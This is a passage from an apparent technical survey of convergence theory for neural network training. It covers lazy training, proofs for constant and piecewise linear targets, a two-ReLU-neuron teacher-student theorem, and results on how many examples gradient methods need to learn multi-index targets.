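‖∇L‖² ≥ σ²‖r‖² = 2σ²L

where σ is the smallest singular value of Jᵀ. The inequality holds with μ = σ² if σ is positive, which means that small parameter changes can adjust all n outputs independently. This requires at least n parameters.

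The remaining difficulty is that J changes during training, so σ could shrink to zero. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) prevent this by multiplying the network's output by a large number α and starting where the output is zero, so that L(0) does not depend on α. μ then grows like α², and the distance bound shrinks like 1/α. Over such a short distance, the derivatives of the original network hardly change, so σ stays close to its initial value and the inequality still holds.

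The two-parameter network shows the effect. Its output on input x is now αuvx, the target function is still x, and training starts at u = 1, v = 0. Training keeps u² − v² at 1, so u² + v² is always at least 1 and the inequality holds with μ = α². With α = 1, the parameters end near (1.27, 0.79). With α = 100, they end near (1.00005, 0.01), only about 0.01 from where they started.

A wide network can have this scaling without an explicit α. If the output is the sum of m randomly initialized neurons times 1/√m, the neurons' contributions largely cancel at the start, and many tiny weight changes can then add up to the required change in output. Chizat and colleagues estimate that, while the loss falls substantially, the derivatives change by a relative amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m as m grows. If the factor is instead 1/m, as in the mean-field limit, their bound does not tend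 to zero.

The exponential proof covers the training loss on a finite sample. For the population loss with a continuous range of inputs, σ is zero because a finite number of parameters cannot adjust every output independently. Chizat and colleagues prove that gradient flow then converges exponentially to a local minimum for large enough α. They assume that the initial output is zero, the loss is strongly convex in the output, and the rank of J is constant near the start, as it is near most starting points. The local minimum is generally not global, because parameters farther from the start may give a lower loss.

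Adding neurons does not guarantee the inequality either. In the teacher-student model with perpendicular teacher neurons, Safran and colleagues prove that when the two networks have equal width, the population loss is strongly convex near each global minimum. With even one extra neuron, this convexity disappears near every global minimum where the loss is smooth, and the inequality fails there for every positive μ. So the extra neuron helps training avoid bad minima but makes the region around the global minima harder to analyse.

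### The price of lazy training

If the parameters barely move, the network's output stays close to

G(θ₀, x) + ∇G(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point and the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. This expression is linear in θ. Training only chooses how to combine the functions in ∇G(θ₀, x), which the random start has already fixed. The hidden neurons' own weights hardly change, so the network does not learn new features, meaning new functions of the input for its hidden neurons to compute.

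Lazy training can make a network worse on new data even when its training loss is zero. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on labels from a teacher network with three neurons and 100 inputs. Increasing the initial weights made training lazy and raised the test error until it matched that of the linear approximation. In a two-dimensional version, the neurons aligned with the teacher's directions from small initial weights, but stayed near their starting points when the initial weights were large. Convolutional image classifiers also lost accuracy as their training became lazier, and ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

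Lazy training also cannot explain why one or two extra neurons help so much in the teacher-student experiments. Safran and colleagues cite an earlier result that lazy training cannot learn even a teacher with a single ReLU neuron unless the student's width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The student networks in their experiments had at most 20 neurons.

Very wide networks are not always lazy, as the mean-field limit shows, but this proof of exponential convergence does not apply in that limit. Petit and colleagues write that there is still no general proof of global convergence for finite nonlinear networks from arbitrary starting points without lazy scaling, a start near a favourable region or special structure in the problem.

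## Complete convergence proofs for simple target functions

For a few simple target functions, mathematicians have proved that training reaches a low loss, without lazy scaling and without assuming that a limit exists. In *A proof of convergence for gradient descent*, Cheridito, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) planned to work up to general targets in stages, starting with constant functions, then straight lines, then functions made of straight pieces, and finally all continuous functions as limits of these. They completed the first stage, constant functions. Results for richer targets have needed concessions, such as many random restarts or training only some of the parameters.

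### Constant targets

Cheridito and colleagues study a network with one input x, h hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

N(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

Training adjusts all 3h + 1 parameters. The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the target function is a constant ξ, so the loss is

L = ∫₀¹ (N(x) − ξ)² dx

The output bias c could fit this target by itself. But training moves the other parameters too, and the proof has to show that they neither get in the way nor run to infinity. It does so by following the quantity

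V = ‖θ‖² + (c − 2ξ)²

Expanding the squares gives

V = Σⱼ (wⱼ² + bⱼ² + vⱼ²) + 2(c − ξ)² + 2ξ²

V equals 2ξ² plus a squared distance from the simplest solution, where c = ξ and every other parameter is zero. The squared error in c is counted twice in this distance.

To see how V changes, note that each neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to vⱼ. It follows that

Σⱼ vⱼ ∂L/∂vⱼ = 2∫(N − c)(N − ξ) dx

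A ReLU neuron's contribution also doubles when wⱼ and bⱼ both double, so the corresponding sum over wⱼ and bⱼ has the same value. The derivative with respect to c is 2∫(N − ξ) dx. Under gradient flow, these add up to

dV/dt = −8∫(N − c)(N − ξ) dx − 8(c − ξ)∫(N − ξ) dx = −8L

So V never rises, which keeps ‖θ‖ below √V(0) for all time. The loss never rises either, so t·L(t) is at most the integral of the loss up to time t, which is at most V(0)/8. This gives

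L(t) ≤ V(0)/(8t)

If ξ = 1 and training starts with ‖θ‖² = 100 and c = 0, then V(0) = 104 and the loss falls below 0.001 within 13,000 units of time. The bound holds for every starting point, without exception.

The same identity shows that if the gradient is zero, then 8L is zero too, so this problem has no saddles and no spurious minima. Inactive neurons do no harm, because changing c can still bring the loss to zero. The term (c − 2ξ)² is essential because ‖θ‖² alone would increase if all parameters started at zero, since c has to grow from 0 to ξ.

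The argument shows that the parameters stay bounded and that the loss tends to zero, but not that the parameters converge to a single point. Jentzen and Riekert later proved that bounded gradient flow trajectories do converge to a single point for ReLU networks with piecewise polynomial targets. Together, the two results prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum.

Cheridito and colleagues also analyze gradient descent. With step size η, one step changes V by at most −8ηL + 2η²‖∇L‖², and ‖∇L‖² is at most (8‖θ‖² + 4)L. If η ≤ 1/(4V(0) + 2), each step therefore lowers V by at least 4ηL. The losses over all steps then sum to at most V(0)/(4η), so the loss tends to zero. In the example above, this condition is η ≤ 1/418.

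The same calculation works for small random batches, with averages over the batch in place of the integrals. A small enough step lowers V whatever examples the batch contains. With a fresh batch at every step, the expected losses again have a finite sum, so the loss tends to zero with probability one even if the step size never shrinks. The batch noise vanishes because one parameter setting fits every example exactly.

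A similar quantity works for deep ReLU networks. With D layers of weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ, where the last bias is c, let

V = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖² + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<D₎ i‖bᵢ‖² + D(c − ξ)²

Under gradient flow, V falls at rate 4DL, which for D = 2 is the rate 8L found above. The factor i compensates for the i − 1 weight matrices that come before a bias and do not multiply it.

### Why the argument stops at constants

For a target function f that is not constant, one can still choose a number k and use V with k in place of ξ. The same calculation then gives

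dV/dt = −8∫(N − k)(N − f) dx = −8L − 8∫(N − f)(f − k) dx

The last integral has no fixed sign, so V can rise. For example, if the network has learned part of the target, so that N = k + s(f − k) with s between 0 and 1, then V rises at rate 8s(1 − s)∫(f − k)² dx. This rise is unavoidable because V measures the distance from a network that outputs the constant k, and a network has to move away from that point to fit any other function.

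The identity still limits how fast the parameters can grow. The product (N − k)(N − f) is never below −(f − k)²/4, so V rises at a rate of at most 2∫(f − k)² dx, and ‖θ‖ grows at most like √t. Cheridito and colleagues prove this bound for k = 0. The bound does not rule out parameters that grow forever, and Gallon and colleagues show that the flow diverges for some targets.

### Straight lines and piecewise linear functions

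Even the target f(x) = x brings back both obstacles that constant targets avoid. Take one neuron that is active on the whole interval from 0 to 1. The network computes (c + vb) + vwx, and with the best choice of c the loss is

(vw − 1)²/12

This is the loss of the two-parameter network up to a constant factor, so it has a strict saddle at v = w = 0, where the loss is 1/12.

The other obstacle is inactive neurons. If every hidden neuron is inactive, gradient descent changes only c, which tends to 1/2, and the loss again stays at 1/12, this time at a spurious local minimum. Each neuron has a 3/8 chance of starting inactive, so a network with ten neurons fails this way about once in 18,000 starts, and no theorem for this target can guarantee success from almost every start.

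Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek classified all the saddles and local minima for straight-line targets with one input, according to the survey of earlier work in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert, 2022). According to the same survey, Cheridito and co-authors proved that gradient descent avoids certain saddles in a special case.

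In *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method*, Jentzen and Riekert (2021) study continuous targets made of straight pieces, and use many random starts because some can fail. The network has one hidden ReLU layer, training adjusts all its parameters, and the input density is positive on an interval and does not change too abruptly. If the network has at least as many hidden neurons as the target has pieces and the step size is small enough, gradient descent from a single standard normal start has a positive probability of success, in which case the loss falls exponentially.

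Jentzen and Riekert analyze the loss near its global minima rather than the path gradient descent takes to them. Averaging over the inputs smooths out the kinks of ReLU, so the loss has continuous second derivatives except where some neuron switches on or off exactly at an end of the interval. They find a set of global minima that forms a smooth surface, and show that the loss curves upward in every direction leaving it. The curve uv = 1 of the two-parameter network has the same property. Gradient descent that starts close enough to such a surface converges to zero loss, and a random starting point is close enough with positive probability.

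The theorem covers gradient descent run from K independent random starts, keeping the run with the lowest loss. As K and then the width grow, the probability that this loss tends to zero approaches one. The theorem gives no lower bound on the probability that a single start succeeds. If that probability were one in a million, a 95% chance of at least one success would require about three million starts. The proof shows only that enough random starts will include one near a solution, not that training overcomes any obstacle on the way to one. People usually train a network only once, so the theorem does little to explain why training works in practice.

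### Increasing targets with only the biases trained

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert prove a result for a single random start, but they freeze all the weights, so gradient flow adjusts only the hidden biases and the output bias. Their main theorem concerns a hidden layer of h neurons with the clipping activation, which is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and equal to its input in between. The target function is strictly increasing, and both it and the input density are continuous and piecewise polynomial.

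The random start gives every neuron a positive input weight wⱼ and a positive output weight vⱼ. The input weights are very large, of order h^β with β above 2.75, and the output weights are of order h^(−α), with α between 3/4 and 1. Each neuron therefore contributes a small, steep step that rises from 0 to vⱼ over an interval of width 1/wⱼ. Changing the neuron's bias slides the step left or right. If the network's output is too high on average where the step rises, gradient flow lowers the bias and the step moves right.

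We can see why most limits have small error by simplifying the steps to vertical jumps. At a critical point where the jumps are separate, the target passes through the midpoint of each jump. Between two neighbouring jumps, the output is flat and the target rises from below it to above it. The error there is at most half the height of the taller jump, and the jumps shrink as the network widens.

Suppose two jumps of height v coincide. The output is then v too low just to the left and v too high just to the right. Moving the jumps apart removes this error on the interval between them, so the loss falls and the point is not a local minimum. Ibragimov and colleagues show that critical points where the loss can be lowered in this way have negative curvature. They then use a theorem of Bah and colleagues to prove that, for almost every starting point, gradient flow does not converge to such a critical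 point.

Bad local minima still exist. If all the steps lie outside the range of the inputs, the hidden biases have zero gradient and the output stays constant. Random initialization makes this unlikely. For inputs between 0 and 1, about a quarter of the steps start inside the interval, and their combined height is of order h^(1−α), which grows with h. A wide network therefore has enough steps there to follow the target.

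The theorem combines these parts. The parameters stay bounded, and by a Łojasiewicz argument they converge to a critical point. For some positive constants C and κ, with probability at least 1 − Ch^(−κ), the loss satisfies

L(t) ≤ Ch^(−κ) + R/t

at all times t, where R depends on the width and on the random start. The theorem thus covers every link except a usable time, since it does not say how large R is or how it grows with h.

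A second theorem covers ReLU networks when gradient flow trains only the hidden biases and the target is convex as well as increasing. Convexity is a natural condition because, with positive weights, each ReLU neuron can only increase the slope of the output.

The proof by Ibragimov and colleagues is limited to gradient flow that uses the exact distribution of the inputs rather than a sample. They expect the proof can be extended to stochastic gradient descent, but consider extending it to the weights extremely hard. They also describe an independent result by Gentile and Welper, who train the hidden biases of a ReLU network with input weights of 1 and random output weights of 1 or −1. Gentile and Welper prove exponential convergence with high probability without requiring an increasing target. Their proof relies on the linearized description of training instead of an analysis of critical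 points.

Ibragimov and colleagues ran ten sets of simulations to test whether this behavior occurs more widely. Two trained only biases, and the other eight trained all parameters of ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers, using stochastic gradient descent or Adam. All ten suggested that training usually gets past the bad local minima and approaches a critical point with a loss slightly above the lowest possible value. This agrees with the later theorem on inactive neurons, which shows that training usually fails to reach the global minimum in wide networks. But a finite run cannot establish that the parameters converge, and no theorem covers most of the networks they simulated.

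The table also includes a result for a network with two hidden neurons, where training adjusts the weights and the conclusion holds for almost every starting point.

| Result | Target | Network | Trained parameters | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheridito and colleagues | Constant | One input, one hidden ReLU layer | All | Loss tends to zero from every start | Uniform inputs, small steps |
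| Jentzen and Riekert | Piecewise linear | One input, one hidden ReLU layer | All | Best of many runs tends to zero loss | Small steps; number of starts and width grow |
| Ibragimov and colleagues | Increasing | One input, one hidden clipping layer | All biases | One run reaches a low loss with high probability | Gradient flow, large width, special random weights |
| Ibragimov and colleagues | Increasing and convex | One input, one hidden ReLU layer | Hidden biases | One run reaches a low loss with high probability | Gradient flow, large width, special random weights |
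| *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* | Sum of two ReLU neurons | Two ReLU neurons, at least two inputs | Input weights | Almost every start converges to a global minimum | Gradient flow, Gaussian inputs, teacher angle up to 90° |

### Two ReLU neurons learning two ReLU neurons

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (October 2026), the teacher has two weight vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1, at an angle α of at most 90°. It computes

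f(x) = max(0, v₁ · x) + max(0, v₂ · x)

The student has the same form, with trainable vectors w₁ and w₂. The inputs are standard Gaussian in any dimension d ≥ 2. Training is gradient flow on the population loss, which is half the mean squared error.

Tian conjectured in 2017 that this loss has no spurious local minima. Tian's proof depended on an inequality checked only numerically, and it did not cover students with one vector inside the cone between v₁ and v₂ and the other outside. Wu, Luo and Lee proved a version in 2018 for perpendicular teacher vectors and student vectors restricted to length 1. The new theorem removes these restrictions when the angle between the teacher vectors is at most 90°. It shows that every critical point with both student vectors nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. The case of obtuse angles remains open.

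The proof finds all these critical points by reducing the number of dimensions. Setting the gradient to zero gives one vector equation for each student neuron. In directions perpendicular to the plane of v₁ and v₂, the teacher's terms are zero, which forces the out-of-plane parts of w₁ and w₂ to be parallel. The four vectors therefore span at most three dimensions. A symmetry argument then shows that if either student vector lies outside the teacher plane, both lie in a plane that contains the bisector v₁ + v₂. This leaves only two-dimensional problems, which the paper solves completely.

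For a 90° teacher, its formulas give the following critical points. For comparison, a student that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of about 0.659.

| Position of the student vectors | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal to v₁ and v₂, in either order | 0 |
| Both of length 0.847, tilted 28.9° from the bisector on opposite sides of the teacher plane | 0.074 |
| One along the bisector with length 1.511, the other opposite with length 0.097 | 0.086 |
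| Both along the bisector, lengths adding up to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| Both opposite the bisector, lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 |

All but the global minimum are strict saddles. The out-of-plane saddles exist only when there are at least three inputs.

### From the bisector to the two teacher neurons

Small starting weights lead training close to one particular saddle. While both student vectors are short, they hardly affect each other, and the teacher turns each of them towards the bisector. The turning speed is inversely proportional to a vector's length, so short vectors align almost at once. They then grow along the bisector. If r₁ and r₂ are their lengths and R is the total length at the saddle, then

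dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = (R − r₁ − r₂)/2

The difference between the lengths stays constant, while the total approaches R like e^(−t). For a 90° teacher,

R = (2/π)(3π/4 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.511

Two short vectors of similar length therefore approach the saddle where each has length about 0.755. Their total length is within 1% of R after about five units of time. By then the loss has fallen by about 87%, but the student's two neurons compute nearly the same function.

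The paper proves that the flow gets arbitrarily close to this saddle if the starting vectors are short enough, similar in length, and not pointing almost opposite the bisector. The bound on the time this takes does not depend on the number of inputs. For Gaussian starts with small enough variance, the last two conditions fail with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

At the saddle, moving the two vectors apart lowers the loss. Let r be their common length, and shift one by δq and the other by −δq, where q is the unit vector in the direction of v₁ − v₂. As in the splitting argument of Safran and colleagues, this raises the combined output slightly near the boundary where the neurons switch on. On that boundary the student outputs zero but the teacher outputs |v₁ · x|, so the extra output reduces the error. Averaging over the Gaussian inputs gives a decrease in loss of μδ² for small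 δ, where

μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr)

Under gradient flow, the split δ then grows like e^(μt). At 90°, the rate μ is 1.414/(π · 0.755) ≈ 0.596. If this rate held throughout, a split of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 15 units of time.

The vectors can also split at right angles to the teacher plane, but at a rate of about 0.298, half that of a split within the plane. A split within the plane adds the most output at the boundary inputs where the teacher's output, and so the error, is largest, whereas a split out of the plane adds output regardless of the size of the error. This is why the student's vectors usually separate towards v₁ and v₂.

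The student neurons align before they split because the signal along the bisector is stronger. It is linear in the input, whereas the signal along the splitting direction is quadratic, which gives the target a leap exponent of 2. Some theories of feature learning simplify the loss by keeping only the correlation between each student neuron and the teacher. The paper shows that for vectors of length 1, this simplified loss has a unique minimum, where all student vectors equal the bisector. The simplified loss can therefore explain the alignment but not the split, which requires the interaction between the two student neurons. For two teacher neurons, the result about the simplified loss holds up to an angle between them of about 127.5°, beyond which the bisector is no longer even a local minimum.

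### How the proof covers almost every start

Gradient training converges to (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁) from every starting point outside a set of zero volume, whether the starting vectors are short or long. The proof has to establish each step in turn and uses most of the tools developed for general losses.

The weights are easy to bound here because both neurons have an output weight of 1, so neither can cancel the other. The mean square of the student's output is therefore at least (‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²)/2. Since the loss never rises, the output stays bounded, and so do the weights. In a network with trainable output weights of both signs, large neurons could cancel each other and this argument would fail.

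The Gaussian average smooths out the ReLU kinks, so the loss has continuous second derivatives wherever both student vectors are nonzero. The loss is not differentiable where either vector is zero, and the flow might reach such a point in finite time. Ruling this out takes up a large part of the proof. A short student vector turns quickly towards directions in which it grows faster, so it can shrink to zero only by staying balanced in a direction that almost all nearby starts move away from. In the hardest case, one student vector approaches v₂ while the other shrinks and points opposite v₁. The shrinking neuron is then active only where the remaining error is close to zero, so the leading force on it vanishes. The paper handles this case by magnifying the neighbourhood of the point, much as Achour and colleagues do at non-strict saddles, and shows that the set of starts leading there has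 zero volume.

A version of the Łojasiewicz inequality for non-smooth functions then implies that every bounded trajectory defined for all time has finite length and converges to a single point. Except for another zero-volume set of starting points, both student vectors are nonzero at this limit, so the gradient there is zero and the limit is one of the points classified above. To exclude the saddles, the proof replaces the loss near its non-smooth points with a smooth function and applies the stable manifold argument for gradient flow. All remaining saddles are strict, so only the global minima are left.

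This chain includes no bound on time. The paper proves a separate estimate for how long the flow takes to leave the neighbourhood of the bisector, but only for structured starts. The two vectors must be short and similar in length, both must have positive components along the bisector, and their components along the splitting direction must have opposite signs and not be too small. By symmetry, at most one in eight Gaussian starts meets the conditions on the signs. For starts that meet all the conditions, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the time is

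T = (1/μ − 1) ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d

up to a bounded error, provided that σ is small enough for the given d. For a 90° teacher, making σ ten times smaller adds about 1.6 units of time, and multiplying the number of inputs by ten adds about 1.2. Both are modest delays, as one would expect near a strict saddle.

The condition on σ keeps the split outside the teacher plane small. There are d − 2 directions outside the plane, and if the initial split in each has size σ, the combined split has size about σ√d. It grows at half the rate of the split within the plane, so it reaches about √(σd) by the time the split within the plane reaches size 1. This is small only if σ is well below 1/d.

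Simulations from ordinary Gaussian starts with σ = 0.0001 matched the predicted dependence on d. The time until the neurons separated grew with the logarithm of d, with a slope close to 1/2, while the remaining time to reach a global minimum hardly changed. The paper leaves open a proof that covers these starts with high probability.

The theorem also assumes unlimited Gaussian data and gradient flow, so it does not cover finite samples or finite steps. It covers only two neurons, and its classification cannot extend to widths from 6 to 20, because Safran and Shamir found spurious minima there.

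## What is proved for more complex target functions

The two-neuron proof shows that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Most theorems about more complex target functions cover only an earlier part of training. They give a number of training steps or examples after which a network has found the few input directions that determine the label.

Such a target has the form

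f(x) = g(u₁ · x, …, uᵣ · x)

where the input x has d coordinates, d is large, and the r directions u₁, …, uᵣ are unknown. Theorists call f a single-index target if r = 1 and a multi-index target otherwise, and they usually assume that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The difficulty is that a random unit vector in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Its overlap with u₁ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs, so a network starts with almost no trace of the directions it has to find.

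### One hidden direction

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies a single weight vector w of length 1, trained on one fresh example per step. The population loss then depends only on the overlap m = w · u with the hidden direction u. The information exponent k is the order of the first nonzero derivative of this loss at m = 0. Near m = 0, the loss is roughly a constant minus cmᵏ for some c > 0, so a larger k makes the loss flatter around the start.

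For Gaussian inputs, k can be computed from the target function. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution, and the one of degree j contributes a term proportional to mʲ. If the network applies the right function g to w · x and only has to find w, then k is the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of g. For example, z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has k = 1, while z³ − 3z has no linear Hermite term and has k = 3.

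A rough calculation shows how this affects training. Under gradient flow, m grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). Starting from 1/√d, it reaches a sizeable value after a time τ of order 1 for k = 1, log d for k = 2 and d^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3. If each step uses one example, T steps of size η must add up to this time, so ηT = τ. The noise moves every coordinate of w by about η√T = τ/√T over those steps. It swamps the starting weights if this is larger than 1/√d, so T must be at least about dτ².

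| Information exponent | Fresh examples needed | With d = 1,000, ignoring constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | between d log d and d(log d)² | 7,000 to 48,000 |
| 3 | d², up to logarithms | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | d³, up to logarithms | 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that slightly more examples than these are enough when training starts with a positive overlap, which happens in half of all random starts. They also prove that, for a wide range of step sizes, the overlap stays near zero throughout training when there are far fewer examples. Removing the linear part of z³ therefore raises the number of examples needed from about a thousand to about a million.

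They divide training into a search phase, in which the overlap is still negligible, and a descent phase, in which it rises towards 1. The descent phase takes at most on the order of d steps for any exponent. For k ≥ 2, the search phase therefore uses almost all of the data.

### Several hidden directions

When a target has several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced the leap exponent to account for this. They write the target as a sum of products, such as x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and put the terms in some order. The leap of a term is the number of variables in it that no earlier term contains. The leap exponent is the smallest value that the largest leap can take across all orderings.

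For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term introduces one variable and the second introduces two, so the leap exponent is 2. This definition applies when each input is 1 or −1. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new variable adds its degree to the count, so x₁² − 1 has a leap exponent of 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network trained on fresh examples needs on the order of d^max(L−1, 1) steps to learn a target with leap exponent L, up to logarithmic factors. Methods that combine fixed features, including lazy training, need on the order of d^D examples or features, where D is the degree of the whole target. Under the conjecture, a product of eight variables takes about d⁷ steps. Adding the product of the first four variables to the target reduces this to about d³, and adding all the other shorter products (x₁, x₁x₂ and so on) reduces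 it to about d. The degree is eight in all three cases, so fixed-feature methods need on the order of d⁸ examples or features for each.

Some targets are harder than the leap exponent in their original coordinates suggests. The terms of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. In the rotated coordinates a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the same target is √2a + a²/2 − b²/2. Since b appears only through its square, finding it requires a leap of 2. With Gaussian inputs, a and b are as good a pair of coordinates as x₁ and x₂, so the relevant exponent is the largest over all rotations. The two-ReLU target has the same structure, with a as the bisector and b as the splitting direction.

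### Comparing x₁ + x₁x₂ with x₁x₂x₃

Consider one neuron with weights w₁, …, w_d, all starting near 1/√d. While the network's output is small, each neuron reduces the loss in proportion to its correlation with the target. For Gaussian inputs and weights of total length 1, this correlation consists of a term proportional to w₁ and a term proportional to w₁w₂ for the target x₁ + x₁x₂. For x₁x₂x₃ it is proportional to w₁w₂w₃. With all constants set to 1, the relevant weights follow

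x₁ + x₁x₂:  dw₁/dt = 1 + w₂,  dw₂/dt = w₁

x₁x₂x₃:  dw₁/dt = w₂w₃,  dw₂/dt = w₁w₃,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂

until they become large. With d = 1,000, they start at about 0.032. For x₁ + x₁x₂, w₁ has reached 0.57 by time 0.5 and w₂ has reached 0.18. Training finds x₁ first, because its signal does not depend on any other weight. As w₁ grows, it amplifies the signal for x₂, which follows soon after.

For x₁x₂x₃, the three weights are still at 0.032 at time 0.5. Each weight's growth rate depends on the product of the other two, which are also tiny, so none can grow first and speed up the others. They grow together and take about 30 units of time to reach 0.5, with more than two thirds of that time spent below 0.1. They follow the same equations as the three-weight network near its non-strict saddle. Since τ is about √d here, the rule of dτ² steps gives about d², or a million steps, compared with about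 a thousand for x₁ + x₁x₂.

Abbe and colleagues prove the d² rate for x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs, up to logarithmic factors and with changes to ordinary training. Only about half the neurons, those that start with the right combination of signs, pick up the three variables. If the first layer stops training even a logarithmic factor too early, its weights have hardly moved, and in a narrow network no choice of output weights fits the target noticeably better than predicting zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂, they rely on their earlier result that targets with leap exponent 1 take on the order of d steps, apart from exceptional choices of coefficients.

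### Low error at a chosen time

None of these results shows that the parameters converge to a local minimum. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the overlap is close to 1 after a stated number of steps. Abbe and colleagues prove for some targets that the population loss is below a chosen ε after a stated number of steps. At the end of Abbe and colleagues' first training phase, the weights on the relevant inputs are at an artificial upper limit, because training would otherwise keep moving them outward.

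For many purposes, a guarantee of this kind is more useful than convergence, because it specifies both a training time and the loss reached by then. A theorem about the limit of training may specify neither. A low loss also implies a small gradient. If a nonnegative loss has curvature at most M everywhere, then wherever the loss is ε, the gradient is at most √(2Mε). For M = 10 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.045. But the loss may still curve slightly downward in some directions, so an analysis that depends on the second-derivative condition needs more than a low loss. Recovering the right directions does not by itself guarantee even a small gradient, since the output weights may still be far from their best values.

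### How the proofs change ordinary training

Most of these proofs train the first layer while the output weights stay fixed, and then train the output weights. The second phase is easy because the problem is convex. In ordinary training, both layers change together. Once the network has learned a direction, the output weights adjust to use it, which reduces the error and shrinks the gradient on the first layer. Training one layer at a time removes this feedback, which is why Abbe and colleagues need an upper limit to stop the weights from growing.

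Ben Arous and colleagues keep the weights on a sphere, which reduces the problem to finding a direction. The weights then cannot grow without bound or shrink to zero. Much of the work in proofs for ordinary training went into handling those two possibilities. The constraint also removes the effect of a neuron's length on how fast its direction changes.

Some proofs use the simplified loss from the previous section, which keeps only the correlation between each neuron and the target. Abbe and colleagues get nearly the same effect by making the output weights tiny during the first phase of training. Each neuron then moves as if the others were absent, which removes the repulsion that separated the two student neurons.

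Other proofs assume that the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular or nearly so. This limits the competition between features but does not eliminate it, as the collapse towards the bisector in the two-neuron example shows. Proofs that avoid this collapse also assume activations without the linear part that causes it.

Some analyses start close to the solution, where the loss may be well behaved. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* notes that these analyses skip the stage when the neurons separate. They also skip the search phase, which takes nearly all of the training time when the information exponent is 2 or more.

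Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, make a different change, and it gives them an actual convergence theorem. In their model, the output weights adjust infinitely fast, so they are always the best ones for the current hidden neurons. The loss then depends only on the distribution of the hidden neurons' input weights. Without a penalty on the output weights, and provided that different teachers always compute different functions, this loss is a constant multiple of

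1 + χ²

where χ² is a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Barboni and colleagues prove that the student's distribution converges to the teacher's at an exponential rate, or at a slower power-law rate with a small penalty.

The input weights must lie in a bounded region. The version without a penalty describes both networks as continuous spreads of neurons. If the teacher had finitely many neurons and the student a continuous spread, the loss would be infinite. The theorem therefore does not describe a small network copying another small network. It also leaves out any delay while the output weights adjust to the features.

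### Learning from about d examples

The product y = x₁x₂x₃ is hard for gradient descent on the squared loss with fresh examples, but other methods can learn it from far less data. The average of y(x₁² − 1) is zero, while the average of y²(x₁² − 1) is 2. If an irrelevant input replaces x₁ in the factor x₁² − 1, the second average is also zero. All three relevant inputs can therefore be identified at second order once the labels are squared.

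*The Generative Leap* (2025) defines an exponent based on the best such transformation of the labels at every stage. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this exponent is at most 2 for all polynomials, piecewise linear functions and intersections of half-spaces. When the exponent is 2, about d examples are enough for an efficient algorithm, and any method needs at least about that many.

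Zhang and colleagues show that a neural network can come close to this limit. They train a two-layer network on a fixed set of n examples, starting from tiny input weights and from pairs of neurons that cancel each other's output. Let ℓᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output, taken at output zero. With the right step size and weight decay, each step then approximately multiplies a neuron's weight vector, up to a scale factor, by the matrix

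S = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

With unlimited data, S would be nonzero only along the hidden directions. A finite sample adds noise of size about √(d/n) in all directions. Repeated multiplication by S amplifies its largest eigenvalues, so the hidden directions grow relative to the noise. A random start has only about 1/√d of its length in any hidden direction, and after T steps this part exceeds the noise if

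n ≥ κ²d^(1+1/T)

up to a constant, where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues that belong to hidden directions. One step requires about d² examples, two steps about d^1.5, and ten steps about d^1.1.

But the same multiplication favours the strongest hidden direction over the others. If κ = 2, ten steps weaken the faintest direction relative to the strongest by a factor of about 1,000. With many more steps, all neurons would point in nearly the same direction and the network could no longer fit the target. Training of the first layer must therefore stop after roughly √(log d / log κ) steps, which is four or five for κ = 2 and a million inputs.

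After that, the algorithm redraws the biases, resets the output weights and trains them on a second data set. The test error tends to zero as d grows, and the number of examples needed is at most d times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d. That factor can still be large in practice. For κ = 2 and a million inputs, the bound on the number of examples is about d^1.45, ignoring constants and logarithms.

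This proof depends on stopping the first phase early, because continuing it to convergence would undo what the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that training both layers together leads to a good stopping time automatically.

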